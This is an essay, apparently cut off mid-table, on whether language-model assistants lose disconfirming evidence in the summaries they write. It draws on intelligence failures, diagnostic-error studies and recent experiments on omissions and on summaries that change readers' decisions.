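# Whether language model analytic assistants suppress disconfirming evidence

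## Disconfirming evidence and the points where an assistant can lose it

An analyst answers questions about things that the person asking cannot examine firsthand. Intelligence agencies employ analysts to judge what a foreign army is about to do, and banks employ them to judge whether a borrower will default. A doctor working towards a diagnosis and an engineer tracing a break-in to a computer network do much the same job. *AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to collect information and work out what it means. A minister who reads the resulting two-page report has no practical way to check it against the cables, photographs and intercepts it is based on.

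Analysts have begun to delegate part of this work to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to process written material and produce written answers. An assistant turns the analyst's question into searches, sorts the results, and passes a selection to the model, which can process only so much at once. The model then writes a summary, often with a conclusion. Some products, known as deep research agents, run all these steps unattended and return a report with citations.

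In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's AI tools would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with its tradecraft standards, flag trends for people to look into, and assist with triage, the sorting of incoming items into those to read and those to set aside (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but also that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported his forecast that AI co-workers would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. At the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks go "much faster" (DiMolfetta,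 *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

An analytic assistant saves time because people read its output instead of the originals. It therefore matters a lot what the assistant keeps from the originals, and most of all whether it keeps the evidence against the leading explanation.

### What counts against a hypothesis

Disconfirming evidence is information that is less probable if the favoured hypothesis is true than if a rival is true. Because the definition is comparative, a disconfirming item need not contradict anything. Suppose a certain kind of report would appear half the time if the favoured hypothesis were true, and nine times in ten if the rival were true. The report would be unsurprising under either hypothesis, but it counts against the favoured one. Someone who looks only for denials and contradictions will miss it.

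An item of evidence counts according to its diagnosticity, or how strongly it separates the hypotheses. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the item's probabilities under two hypotheses. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* frames this as how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. If it is three times as likely, the factor is 3. An item with a factor of 1 doesn't change the odds, however vivid or secret it is.

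In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) translated findings from cognitive psychology for CIA analysts. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* illustrates diagnosticity with a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. A longer example uses invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten to strike and do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some, because they are more likely if a strike is coming.

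Heuer also observes that most of the evidence behind a favoured explanation fits its rivals too, so a judgement that seems to rest on a mass of material in fact rests on a few items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out a more general, Bayesian version of this point, in which evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If a summary omits the item that undermines a weak hypothesis, that hypothesis can still look sound.

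An anomaly, by contrast, is an item that fits none of the hypotheses under consideration well. The two overlap, because an item can be improbable under several hypotheses and still be more probable under one than another. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* gives an example in which something is missing, and the owner may have misplaced it, a friend may have borrowed it, or a thief may have taken it. The owner then sees the car in the driveway. This makes both borrowing and theft less credible, but it reduces the credibility of theft far more, so it still favours borrowing over theft.

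An anomaly is troublesome when it counts equally against every listed hypothesis. Suppose an item has one chance in a thousand of appearing under A and the same under B. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a program that ranked items by how well they separated A from B would rank it last. Now add a third explanation, C, which nobody took seriously and which has a prior probability of 1%, with A and B sharing the rest equally. If the item would appear half the time under C, the probability of C rises to about 83%. The item did not help distinguish A from B because the right explanation was not on the list.

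### Ten reports

Satellite images show troops gathering near a border. Hypothesis A is that they are on exercise, and hypothesis B is that they are preparing to attack. The analyst starts at even odds and receives ten reports. Nine of them favour A weakly, by 1.2 to 1 each: footage of rehearsals on state television, for instance, which might appear 60% of the time during an exercise and 50% of the time before an attack. The tenth is a report that field hospitals near the border have taken delivery of blood. Give that a 2% chance during an exercise and a 40% chance before an attack, and it favours B by 20 to 1. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is standard. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the rule in its odds form:

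odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Nine reports that each favour A by 1.2 to 1 multiply to odds of about 5.16 to 1 in favour of A. The tenth report divides those odds by 20, leaving about 0.26 to 1. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability of A is just over 20%. Without the tenth report, it would be about 84%.

US intelligence agencies have official terms for those two probabilities. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, uses "unlikely" for 20–45% and "very likely" for 80–95%. An analyst with the whole file should therefore call an exercise unlikely, while an analyst with nine-tenths of it should call one very likely. A decision flip occurs when a reader of the summary reaches a different decision from a reader of the source, for example if a commander leaves the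 reserves at home after reading "very likely" but would have called them up after reading "unlikely".

Counting items is the wrong way to judge the shortened file, which kept nine out of ten, because the items differ in weight. It would take seventeen weak reports to outweigh the one about the blood.

The multiplication assumes that the reports are independent given the truth about A and B. If all nine weak reports trace back to a single press release, they count as one report, and without the tenth the analyst should put the probability of A at about 55%. The number of documents that agree is therefore a poor measure of how strong a case is.

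### Where the tenth report can go missing

The blood delivery has to survive five steps between the world and the reader's judgement, and it can fail at any of them.

The assistant's searches may never find the disconfirming evidence. When the analyst asks about the exercise, the assistant searches for exercises, manoeuvres and the names of the units, but the delivery is recorded in a medical logistics file that uses none of those words. To find it, the assistant has to start from the other hypothesis and search for what else would have to be happening if an attack were planned. Heuer's chapter recommends doing this for every hypothesis, because each one leads to different questions and different evidence. The chapter also points out that the most revealing evidence is sometimes an absence, such as a step that an army would have taken before attacking but has not. A document search won't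 reveal an absence unless somebody has first worked out what ought to be there. This kind of loss is the hardest to notice from outside, because the output contains no sign of the queries that the assistant did not run.

Suppose the search does return the report, along with four hundred others, and the assistant passes forty to the model. Triage usually ranks items by how closely they match the analyst's wording of the question, so a note about blood stocks would rank low for a question about manoeuvres. A loss at this stage can at least be traced, because a log of what the system retrieved and discarded would show where the report went.

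An assistant can keep a report during triage and still leave it out of the summary. It can summarize nine reports that agree in one sentence, but the one that disagrees needs its own sentence, and perhaps another to explain why that report matters. Under a tight length limit, the assistant may drop the disagreeing report because of the space it takes, regardless of its importance.

A summary can also include a report but understate its weight as evidence. "Some medical supplies have also reached the area" is accurate and would pass a check for factual errors. But a reader who takes it as a mild hint of attack, worth 1.2 to 1, ends at about 81% for an exercise, which is still "very likely" and only three points below where the reader would be without the sentence. To reach even odds, the reader would have to understand that the item is worth about five to one. That weight often depends on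 a detail, such as that the supplies were blood, which keeps for only a few weeks, or that the source saw the crates in person. ODNI requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources partly for this reason. A summary can also overstate the weight of evidence, for example by presenting nine repeats of one press release as nine separate reports.

Finally, the summary may report the blood delivery in full and explain its significance, yet still conclude that an exercise is very likely. A careful reader will catch the mistake from the information given, but a hurried one may not, because the same directive asks for the main analytic message up front and many readers stop there. Such a summary also meets the directive's requirement to acknowledge significant contrary information, even if that information had no effect on the conclusion.

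These steps can repeat or run out of order. An agent that searches in several rounds bases its later queries on what it has already found, so an early lean towards A can shape what it looks for next. Human analysts do something similar, called premature closure, when they settle on an explanation before checking the alternatives.

### General loss and selective loss

Every summary leaves things out, whether a person or a machine writes it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". It suggests that well-designed AI tools could record each step of the work in a searchable log, so that readers would no longer depend on the finished summary alone.

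General loss occurs when an assistant drops information of every kind because its output is shorter than its input. Selective loss occurs when it drops disconfirming evidence more often than equally important supporting evidence. Only selective loss would show that assistants suppress disconfirming evidence, and a single missing report is not enough to establish it.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant picks five of the ten reports at random. Half the time it leaves out the blood delivery, and the reader, who sees five weak reports, puts the probability of A at about 71%. The other half of the time it includes the blood delivery with four weak reports, and the reader puts A at about 9%. Both figures are far from the 20% that the full file supports, so this is a bad assistant. But it doesn't favor the leading explanation, because if the file had one strong report for A and nine weak ones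 for B, random selection would produce errors just as often and just as large in the other direction.

The blood delivery report should therefore be compared with a report that favours A by 20 to 1, placed in the same file. The loss is general if the assistant drops each report from half its summaries, but selective if it drops the contrary report from half and the supporting one from a fifth. Comparing the blood delivery report with the nine weak reports would mislead, because an assistant that sensibly kept the strongest items would keep the contrary report more often than any of the weak ones, and would seem to favour contrary evidence.

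Small differences of this kind add up along the chain. If each of the five steps preserves a supporting item 95% of the time and an equally important contrary item 90% of the time, 77% of the supporting items will come through all five intact, compared with 59% of the contrary ones. An auditor looking at only one step might call the gap there noise.

"Suppress" here describes an effect and implies no intent by the model or the company that built it. Even an innocent rule such as "keep what several documents agree on" would be enough to remove contrary evidence. In the border file, that rule removes the blood delivery, while a supporting report of the same strength might well survive because it resembles the other nine.

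The two kinds of loss may also need different remedies. A longer summary reduces general loss almost by definition, but it doesn't necessarily reduce selective loss, because an assistant can fill the extra page with more detail from the nine reports that agree.

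## How human analysts have missed contrary evidence

An assistant that misses contrary evidence might still miss less of it than the analyst it works for. Analysts worked without such assistants until recently, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes item by item, which provides a human record for comparison. That record overrepresents failures because governments don't appoint commissions to study estimates that turned out right.

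### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgment. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear work after 1991.

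Two inquiries reviewed the prewar intelligence files on Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, known as the WMD Commission, followed in 2005 and covered Iraq in its *Case Study*.

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy since 2001. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those in the Nasser 81, a rocket Iraq already made. They were also made of the same alloy, whose use Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts work, circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001 and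 argued that the tubes were for rockets. The State Department's bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed.

The contrary evidence was therefore circulating with experts' support, but it did not reach some of the people who most needed it. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, judged rocket use "highly unlikely". Yet its two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. CIA analysts took the center's opinion as expert support and grew more confident.

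The CIA also misjudged what the evidence could show. Every agency agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as a sign that Iraq meant to use them that way. But this hardly favors the centrifuge hypothesis if the tubes could also work in rockets. An exact match with an existing rocket is much better evidence for deciding between the two. Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets had almost no diagnostic value, but analysts at the CIA and the Army center read it as a cover story, and so as support for the centrifuge theory. The WMD Commission concluded that by then some analysts held a hypothesis that "literally could not be disproved".

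The drafters recorded the dissents about the tubes in the estimate. The Department of Energy still joined the majority in judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, relying on other evidence that the commission found flimsy. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since spring 2001, but George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had not known of the disagreement until the drafting began in September 2002.

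The biological judgement relied on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused the Americans direct access, and the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 of his reports. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set this evidence aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his story, and speculated that Iraq had put up the wall temporarily to deceive American intelligence. By the time CIA officers interviewed Curveball in March 2004, travel records had persuaded most analysts that he was lying. He could not explain the wall when the officers asked him about it.

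Doubts about Curveball himself got further, but they were given less weight as they were passed on. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the case. On 19 December one of his subordinates argued against relying on Curveball in a heated meeting with a CIA weapons analyst who believed him. The deputy director's assistant, who had called the meeting, drafted a summary the next day. The summary began with five reasons to believe Curveball and mentioned only near the end, in a question-and-answer section, that the foreign intelligence service might be downgrading its view of him.

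The WMD Commission found that officers' criticism of Curveball became less pointed when they put it in writing and as it rose through the agency. Participants have different memories of how high it got. The commission found no evidence that it reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found something closer to selective loss of evidence than to the general loss expected in a large bureaucracy. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied that Iraq had the weapons were lying or ignorant, and valued the sources who reported them. When UN inspectors visited a vaccine institute in late 2002 and found no weapons work there, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled an informant linked to an Iraqi exile group a fabricator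 in May 2002, but his reporting was back in finished intelligence by July. Poor record-keeping partly explains this, since the agency never recalled his report, but it doesn't explain why analysts trusted sources according to which side they supported.

### Israel, October 1973

In the first week of October 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence had to judge whether it was seeing an exercise or preparations for a real attack. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, Yom Kippur. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), traced the failure to anticipate the attack largely to a doctrine officers called "the conception". According to this doctrine, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt. The commission found that the doctrine was obsolete by the time of the attack.

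Under the doctrine, a belief about Egyptian aircraft determined whether analysts expected an attack on either front. If Egypt was not ready, Syria would not attack either, so Syrian troops near the border had to be there for some other reason. Military Intelligence's research department had received numerous warning reports and knew that the deployment was unprecedented in its size and in how it faced the front lines. The department explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as part of an exercise like earlier ones. Either explanation might have been reasonable alone, but needing both at once should have made each look less likely, because a joint attack would explain both deployments.

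In Washington, rival agencies at least continued to present the contrary view. Israel had only one body evaluating intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all received the same evaluation. On Friday 5 October the department became less confident, but it still rated war as "low probability", or even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning Eliyahu Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, warned based on new information that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

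David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost his post over the failure. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he later said he would have mobilised sooner if he had received more of the information. The commission thought the information he already had should have led him to recommend a partial call-up at the start of that week. Elazar had an obvious interest in saying this, but he may have had enough information to act on and still have been told too little.

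### Premature closure in medicine

In medicine, the failures are many and individually small. For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) gathered 100 cases from voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. They reviewed the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths.

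Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Organisational faults contributed to 65 cases and faults of perception or reasoning to 74, so 46 involved both. The most common single cause was premature closure. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Premature closure was also among the three most common types of mistake in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, an international study that used the doctors' own explanations. Its researchers assigned each misdiagnosis to a single category, although they acknowledge that the causes may depend on one another. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, collected a larger set of 583 errors by asking clinicians to describe missed or delayed diagnoses. That method can only capture errors that somebody noticed and chose to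 report.

A newer study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. Two internists read the records of admissions to five Swiss hospitals in random order until they had found at least 50 patients with an error. They found 52 among 347 patients, a rate of 15%. In 40 of the 52, doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or considered it late. In 26, they had put too much weight on a competing diagnosis. The checklist used for these counts has no entry for premature closure, and its category for failing to consider the right diagnosis also covers illnesses nobody thought of. The study therefore supports the general picture from 2005 but doesn't confirm that premature closure is the leading cause.

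One of the Swiss patients arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and gave antibiotics. They also suspected a blood clot in the lungs. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they blamed the clot, although an ultrasound of the heart had shown no sign of the strain that a large clot tends to cause. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. The reviewers judged that the doctors had misread an important physical finding and given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

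### What a record of failures can establish

Investigators looking into a failure can establish that contrary evidence existed, who had it and what they did with it. They are much worse at establishing whether those people should have known better, because the investigators already know the outcome. For example, the wall looks like decisive evidence to someone who knows that Curveball lied.

The investigators were aware that hindsight could affect their judgment. The WMD Commission called it an "occupational hazard" and faulted analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq had weapons harden, but not for the suspicion itself. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had its staff try to disregard postwar discoveries until they had finished analysing the prewar material. By its second report, the Agranat Commission was cautioning against too much criticism of army intelligence (JTA, *Second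 Agranat Committee Report Cautions Against Too Much Criticism of Army Intelligence*).

Marx and colleagues read their charts in chronological order for the same reason, but their results show that the judgement is still hard. Working separately, the two reviewers agreed on only 18 errors. Most of the other errors came from 48 patients they had at first disagreed about.

Selection is a more serious problem than hindsight, because explaining away contrary evidence is often the right thing to do. In November 1990, US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had hidden one and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. An analyst in 1990 who had interpreted the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment would have been right.

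Even the correct explanation of the aluminium tubes, that they were for rockets, had evidence against it. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's rocket makers had previously used tubes well below the standard they were now demanding from abroad, and that just before the war they were accepting poorer ones made at home. Accepting lower-quality tubes would be odd if the rockets needed such precise ones. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors, and kept to the rocket explanation. It too was discounting contrary evidence, apparently correctly, but a study of intelligence failures would not normally include such a case.

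Medical studies have the same gap. *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, published on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, notes that neither autopsies nor malpractice claims give a complete count of errors. The Swiss study has a proper count of patients, but its reviewers looked for contributing factors only where they had found an error. They judged that doctors had overweighted a competing diagnosis in half of those 52 patients. If doctors held just as firmly to their first idea in half of the 295 patients without an error, the habit would be equally common in right and wrong diagnoses and could not help tell them apart.

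### Whether the bias is overstated

Some psychologists who study intelligence work think analysts are less biased than their reputation suggests. Dhami and Careless (2019) asked 113 analysts how often they would use particular strategies, without telling them that trainers and managers had classed each one as deliberative or intuitive. The analysts reported using deliberative strategies more often at three of the six stages of their work, and both kinds equally often at the other three. In a later analysis of a trial with 50 analysts, only a small minority had judged hypotheses by adding up the supporting evidence alone.

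The Iraq files partly support this view. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence harshly criticized the weapons estimate, but it found the CIA's main paper on Iraq's links to terrorism careful and measured. That paper came from the same agency in the same months. Officials had questioned the terrorism analysts repeatedly, and some of the analysts went back to the reports and found information they had overlooked. On weapons, the committee found no sign that anyone had used formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as a red team that argues the other side.

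The survey measured what analysts think they do, which can differ from what they actually do. Arye Shalev, who ran the Israeli research department in 1973, told the Agranat Commission that he had been flexible about the conception and willing to reassess it. The commission compared this claim with his department's documents and his statements in meetings, and found that his evaluations had never departed from the conception.

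Deliberate thinking is not much of a safeguard either. The CIA studied Iraq's aluminium tubes deliberately, using laboratory tests, outside contractors and comparisons with old centrifuge designs. But it ran some of the tests without the Department of Energy's experts, and an analyst told the Senate committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The sceptics may well be right about ordinary analytic work. The worst losses came where a whole organisation already shared an answer, and a survey of individual habits would not detect that.

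### Points of loss to compare with assistants

People sometimes stopped searching because they thought they had the answer. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. The WMD Commission found that the agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. In 1973 Zeira did not use additional measures that might have produced important information. Doctors ordered a needed test late or not at all in 31 of the 52 Swiss cases, though the records don't always show why. An assistant that bases its searches on the leading hypothesis could miss contrary evidence in much the same way.

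Analysts have also missed contrary evidence because of how it was sorted and distributed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA kept most biological weapons analysts at other agencies from seeing cables about the reliability of two sources on the mobile laboratories. A model is in the same position when it receives only what an earlier program selects for it.

More often, people had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. Analysts knew about the wall, Military Intelligence knew about the troops, and the Swiss doctors had seen the leg. A test that only checks whether an assistant mentions contrary evidence would miss this error.

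When analysts condensed the evidence, they dropped the doubts attached to it. The WMD Commission found that the short articles in the President's Daily Brief left little room for doubt and their headlines left none, while a series of reports from one source looked like confirmation. Analysts also built one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it new, based largely on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. That judgement rested largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck, a possible indicator of such activity. An assistant that summarises earlier summaries could lose uncertainty in the same way.

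An assistant might do better than people in cases like that of the CIA division chief, who knew that Curveball could be a fabricator but didn't know how much depended on him. An assistant with access to both the warning and the draft estimate could have connected the two. But the CIA's restrictions on sharing information might have denied it that access, as they denied it to many human analysts.

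## Experiments on what summaries leave out

An experimenter can choose the documents and compare every summary with them, including the summaries that would have misled nobody. This removes the selection problem in the human record, where inquiries start from a mistake and work back to the evidence, but omissions are still hard to see.

A checker can find false statements by looking in the source for support for each sentence of a summary, but this doesn't reveal omissions because there is no sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that everything in a summary can be supported while a condition or qualification that the source's meaning depends on is missing. They test for one fact at a time by replacing it in the source with an alternative of the same type, leaving the summary unchanged, and measuring how much this changes the probability that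 a language model assigns to the summary. If the border file said "tents" instead of "blood", a summary that mentioned the blood should become much less probable, while one that left it out should stay about as probable.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure in model-written summaries of patient records. This finding covers omissions of any kind, not only of disconfirming evidence. Lin's remedy is a detector trained on summaries clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. It predicts which sentences in the notes a clinician would have included, then flags those the model left out. The detector may do little against premature closure, though, because if doctors tended to leave out signs that did not fit their diagnosis, it has learned to treat those signs as unimportant.

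### How often a summary changes the decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, judge a summary by whether someone who reads it would make the same decision as someone who reads the source. They call this property information fidelity. With this approach, they don't have to list in advance what a good summary contains.

The study used 597 documents that companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, produced in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. About half were the sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results. The rest were transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present results and answer questions. A language model was instructed to pick the most material facts from each document and put one in each bullet. It reduced each document to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.

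Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the readers. Each read either the document or the summary and assigned probabilities to three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a fall of more than 5% ("bear"), a rise of more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text. They counted a decision flip when the most probable outcome after the summary differed from the most probable outcome after the source. They also measured smaller movements with the total variation distance, which adds up the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

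distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

Suppose a reader of the source assigns 20% to bear, 50% to neutral and 30% to bull, and a reader of the summary assigns 10%, 35% and 55%. The distance is half the sum of the differences, (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25, and the decision changes from neutral to bull.

When models read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead of the original filing, 31.5% of their decisions flipped. Some of those would have flipped anyway, because a model can give different answers when it reads the same text twice. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the models reread the original filings, and 7.0% of decisions flipped. On earnings calls, 24.9% flipped after a summary and 5.7% after a rereading. They tested four summarising models, and each produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did.

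Lee and colleagues varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets on a subset of 150 documents. The probabilities moved less as the summaries grew, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

These readers were small, inexpensive models, and people may respond differently to the same summaries. The flip rate also misses cases where a summary omits evidence that would have weakened the reader's conclusion without reversing it. Suppose the blood delivery in the border file favoured an attack by only 3 to 1. The whole file would then put the probability of an exercise at about 63%, and a summary without the blood would put it at 84%. The reader would be far too confident but would still choose "exercise", so no flip would be counted. The total variation distance would be about 0.21, but it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the reader has become too confident or too doubtful.

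### Headline facts without their qualifiers

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each filing into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal about the investment, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how a reader should interpret a headline fact, such as a caveat, an offsetting cost, a comparison with last year, or a warning that a gain will not recur. Boilerplate covers background and procedure.

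Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries, which implies that the summaries were only about 30% as likely to include a context fact as any other fact. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets, and their summaries kept most of the context.

In a Lockheed Martin earnings call, for example, managers said the opportunity in Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that charges on older programmes did not guarantee an end to problems there. One model's summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning about older programmes. Gemini classified the full transcript as neutral and this summary as bullish.

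To test whether missing context caused the flips, Lee and colleagues added the missing context facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision and had the model read them again. On filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%, so the extra length does not explain the difference. On earnings calls, the missing context restored the decision in 33% of cases and the other facts in 19–27%. Missing context therefore causes some flips, but most remained after it was added back.

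The experiment's instructions may have led the model to omit more caveats. The rule of one fact per bullet prevented the model from attaching a caveat to the headline it qualified, and a caveat seldom looks material on its own. The model therefore had to choose between giving a bullet to a caveat and giving it to a sales figure. An assistant without that rule might omit fewer caveats, although any tight limit creates some of the same pressure.

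Summaries can also lose words that express doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions. Shortening mainly removed conversational hedges, the hesitant expressions people use in speech, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. This matters to an analyst working from interviews, because a source may never state a doubt formally.

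### Whether the loss runs in one direction

The summaries dropped context facts more often than other facts, but this doesn't show that they favoured the leading hypothesis. A caveat can soften bad news as easily as good news, as when a company explains that a loss came from a single lawsuit. Lee and colleagues labelled facts by their role relative to a headline, not by whether they favoured buying or selling. To show selective loss in the sense used here, they would need to compare how often summaries drop equally important facts for and against the decision that the source favours.

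The direction of the errors gives some indirect evidence against a uniform bias. Some summarisers moved readers towards bearish decisions and others towards bullish ones, often on the same company. When two models summarised the same document, the resulting decisions agreed only about 75% of the time. If language models shared a tendency to protect whichever view was ahead, or to be optimistic, their summaries should have pushed readers the same way.

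A tilt in one model can still produce selective loss for the person using it. If an assistant tilts towards good news, an analyst who expects a company to do well will see too little of the evidence against that view. A colleague who uses the same assistant but expects the company to do badly will see too little of the evidence that supports their view. Averaged over both analysts, the bias against disconfirming evidence would vanish, even though both summaries would be unfair.

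Older work on company disclosures points to amplification instead. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, found that summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals and summaries of negative ones more negative. Selective loss would produce that pattern, but so could the removal of neutral padding, and a score that measures emotional words relative to length cannot distinguish the two. For example, in a document with 30 positive, 20 negative and 950 neutral words, the positive words exceed the negative ones by 1% of the total. In a summary with 15 positive, 10 negative and 75 neutral words, the excess is 5%, although the summary has lost exactly half of the positive words and half of the negative ones.

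### Asking for caveats and auditing several summaries

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce flips with a new prompt for the summariser, which required it to keep the comparisons, caveats and offsetting evidence that a reader would need to interpret each point. With the same limit of 20 bullets, flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. On earnings calls they fell from 24.9% to 22.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

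Besides asking for caveats, the prompt told the summariser that a reader would make a bear, neutral or bull decision, and instructed it to preserve the source's dominant signal. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the caveats. An analyst worried about contrary evidence might not want the instruction about the dominant signal, because a summariser could follow it by favouring whichever side was ahead. On filings, the average distance between readers' probabilities also fell, from 0.153 to 0.096, so the prompt did not preserve the decision simply by inflating confidence.

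In the second remedy, two models each write a summary with the improved prompt, and an agent looks for points where the summaries differ. It searches the source for the disputed claims, reads at least four short passages, and chooses the summary that overclaims less. If the two overclaim about equally, it chooses the one that covers more of the important passages. The agent may not edit the chosen summary, because editing tended to make summaries worse in early trials.

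The share of decisions that flipped fell to 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on calls. Most of the improvement on filings came from the prompt, and the further gain from auditing could have been due to chance. On calls, the audit beat a random choice between the same two summaries by 3.7 percentage points, a statistically significant difference.

An audit that checks only where two summaries disagree also cannot find what both omit. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes a check of 220 company filings for which four models had all recorded no threshold in the firm's loan conditions. Sixteen of the filings did contain one, and every miss came from a rule that all four models shared.

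### Science summaries that claim too much

A scientific finding is usually limited to particular patients, a particular dose and a particular number of weeks. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten models kept such limits across 4,900 summaries. They called a conclusion generalised if it dropped the reference to a specific group, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

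One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and left out the dose, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

Across all models, summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the abstracts themselves had. Models also made the opposite error and narrowed broad conclusions, but the raw counts exaggerate the difference. Of the 100 medical abstracts used for the newer models, 80 had restricted conclusions that a model could broaden and only 20 had generalised ones that it could narrow. Dividing by those totals gives a fairer comparison for the plain request to summarise:

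| Model | Restricted conclusions broadened | Generalised conclusions narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
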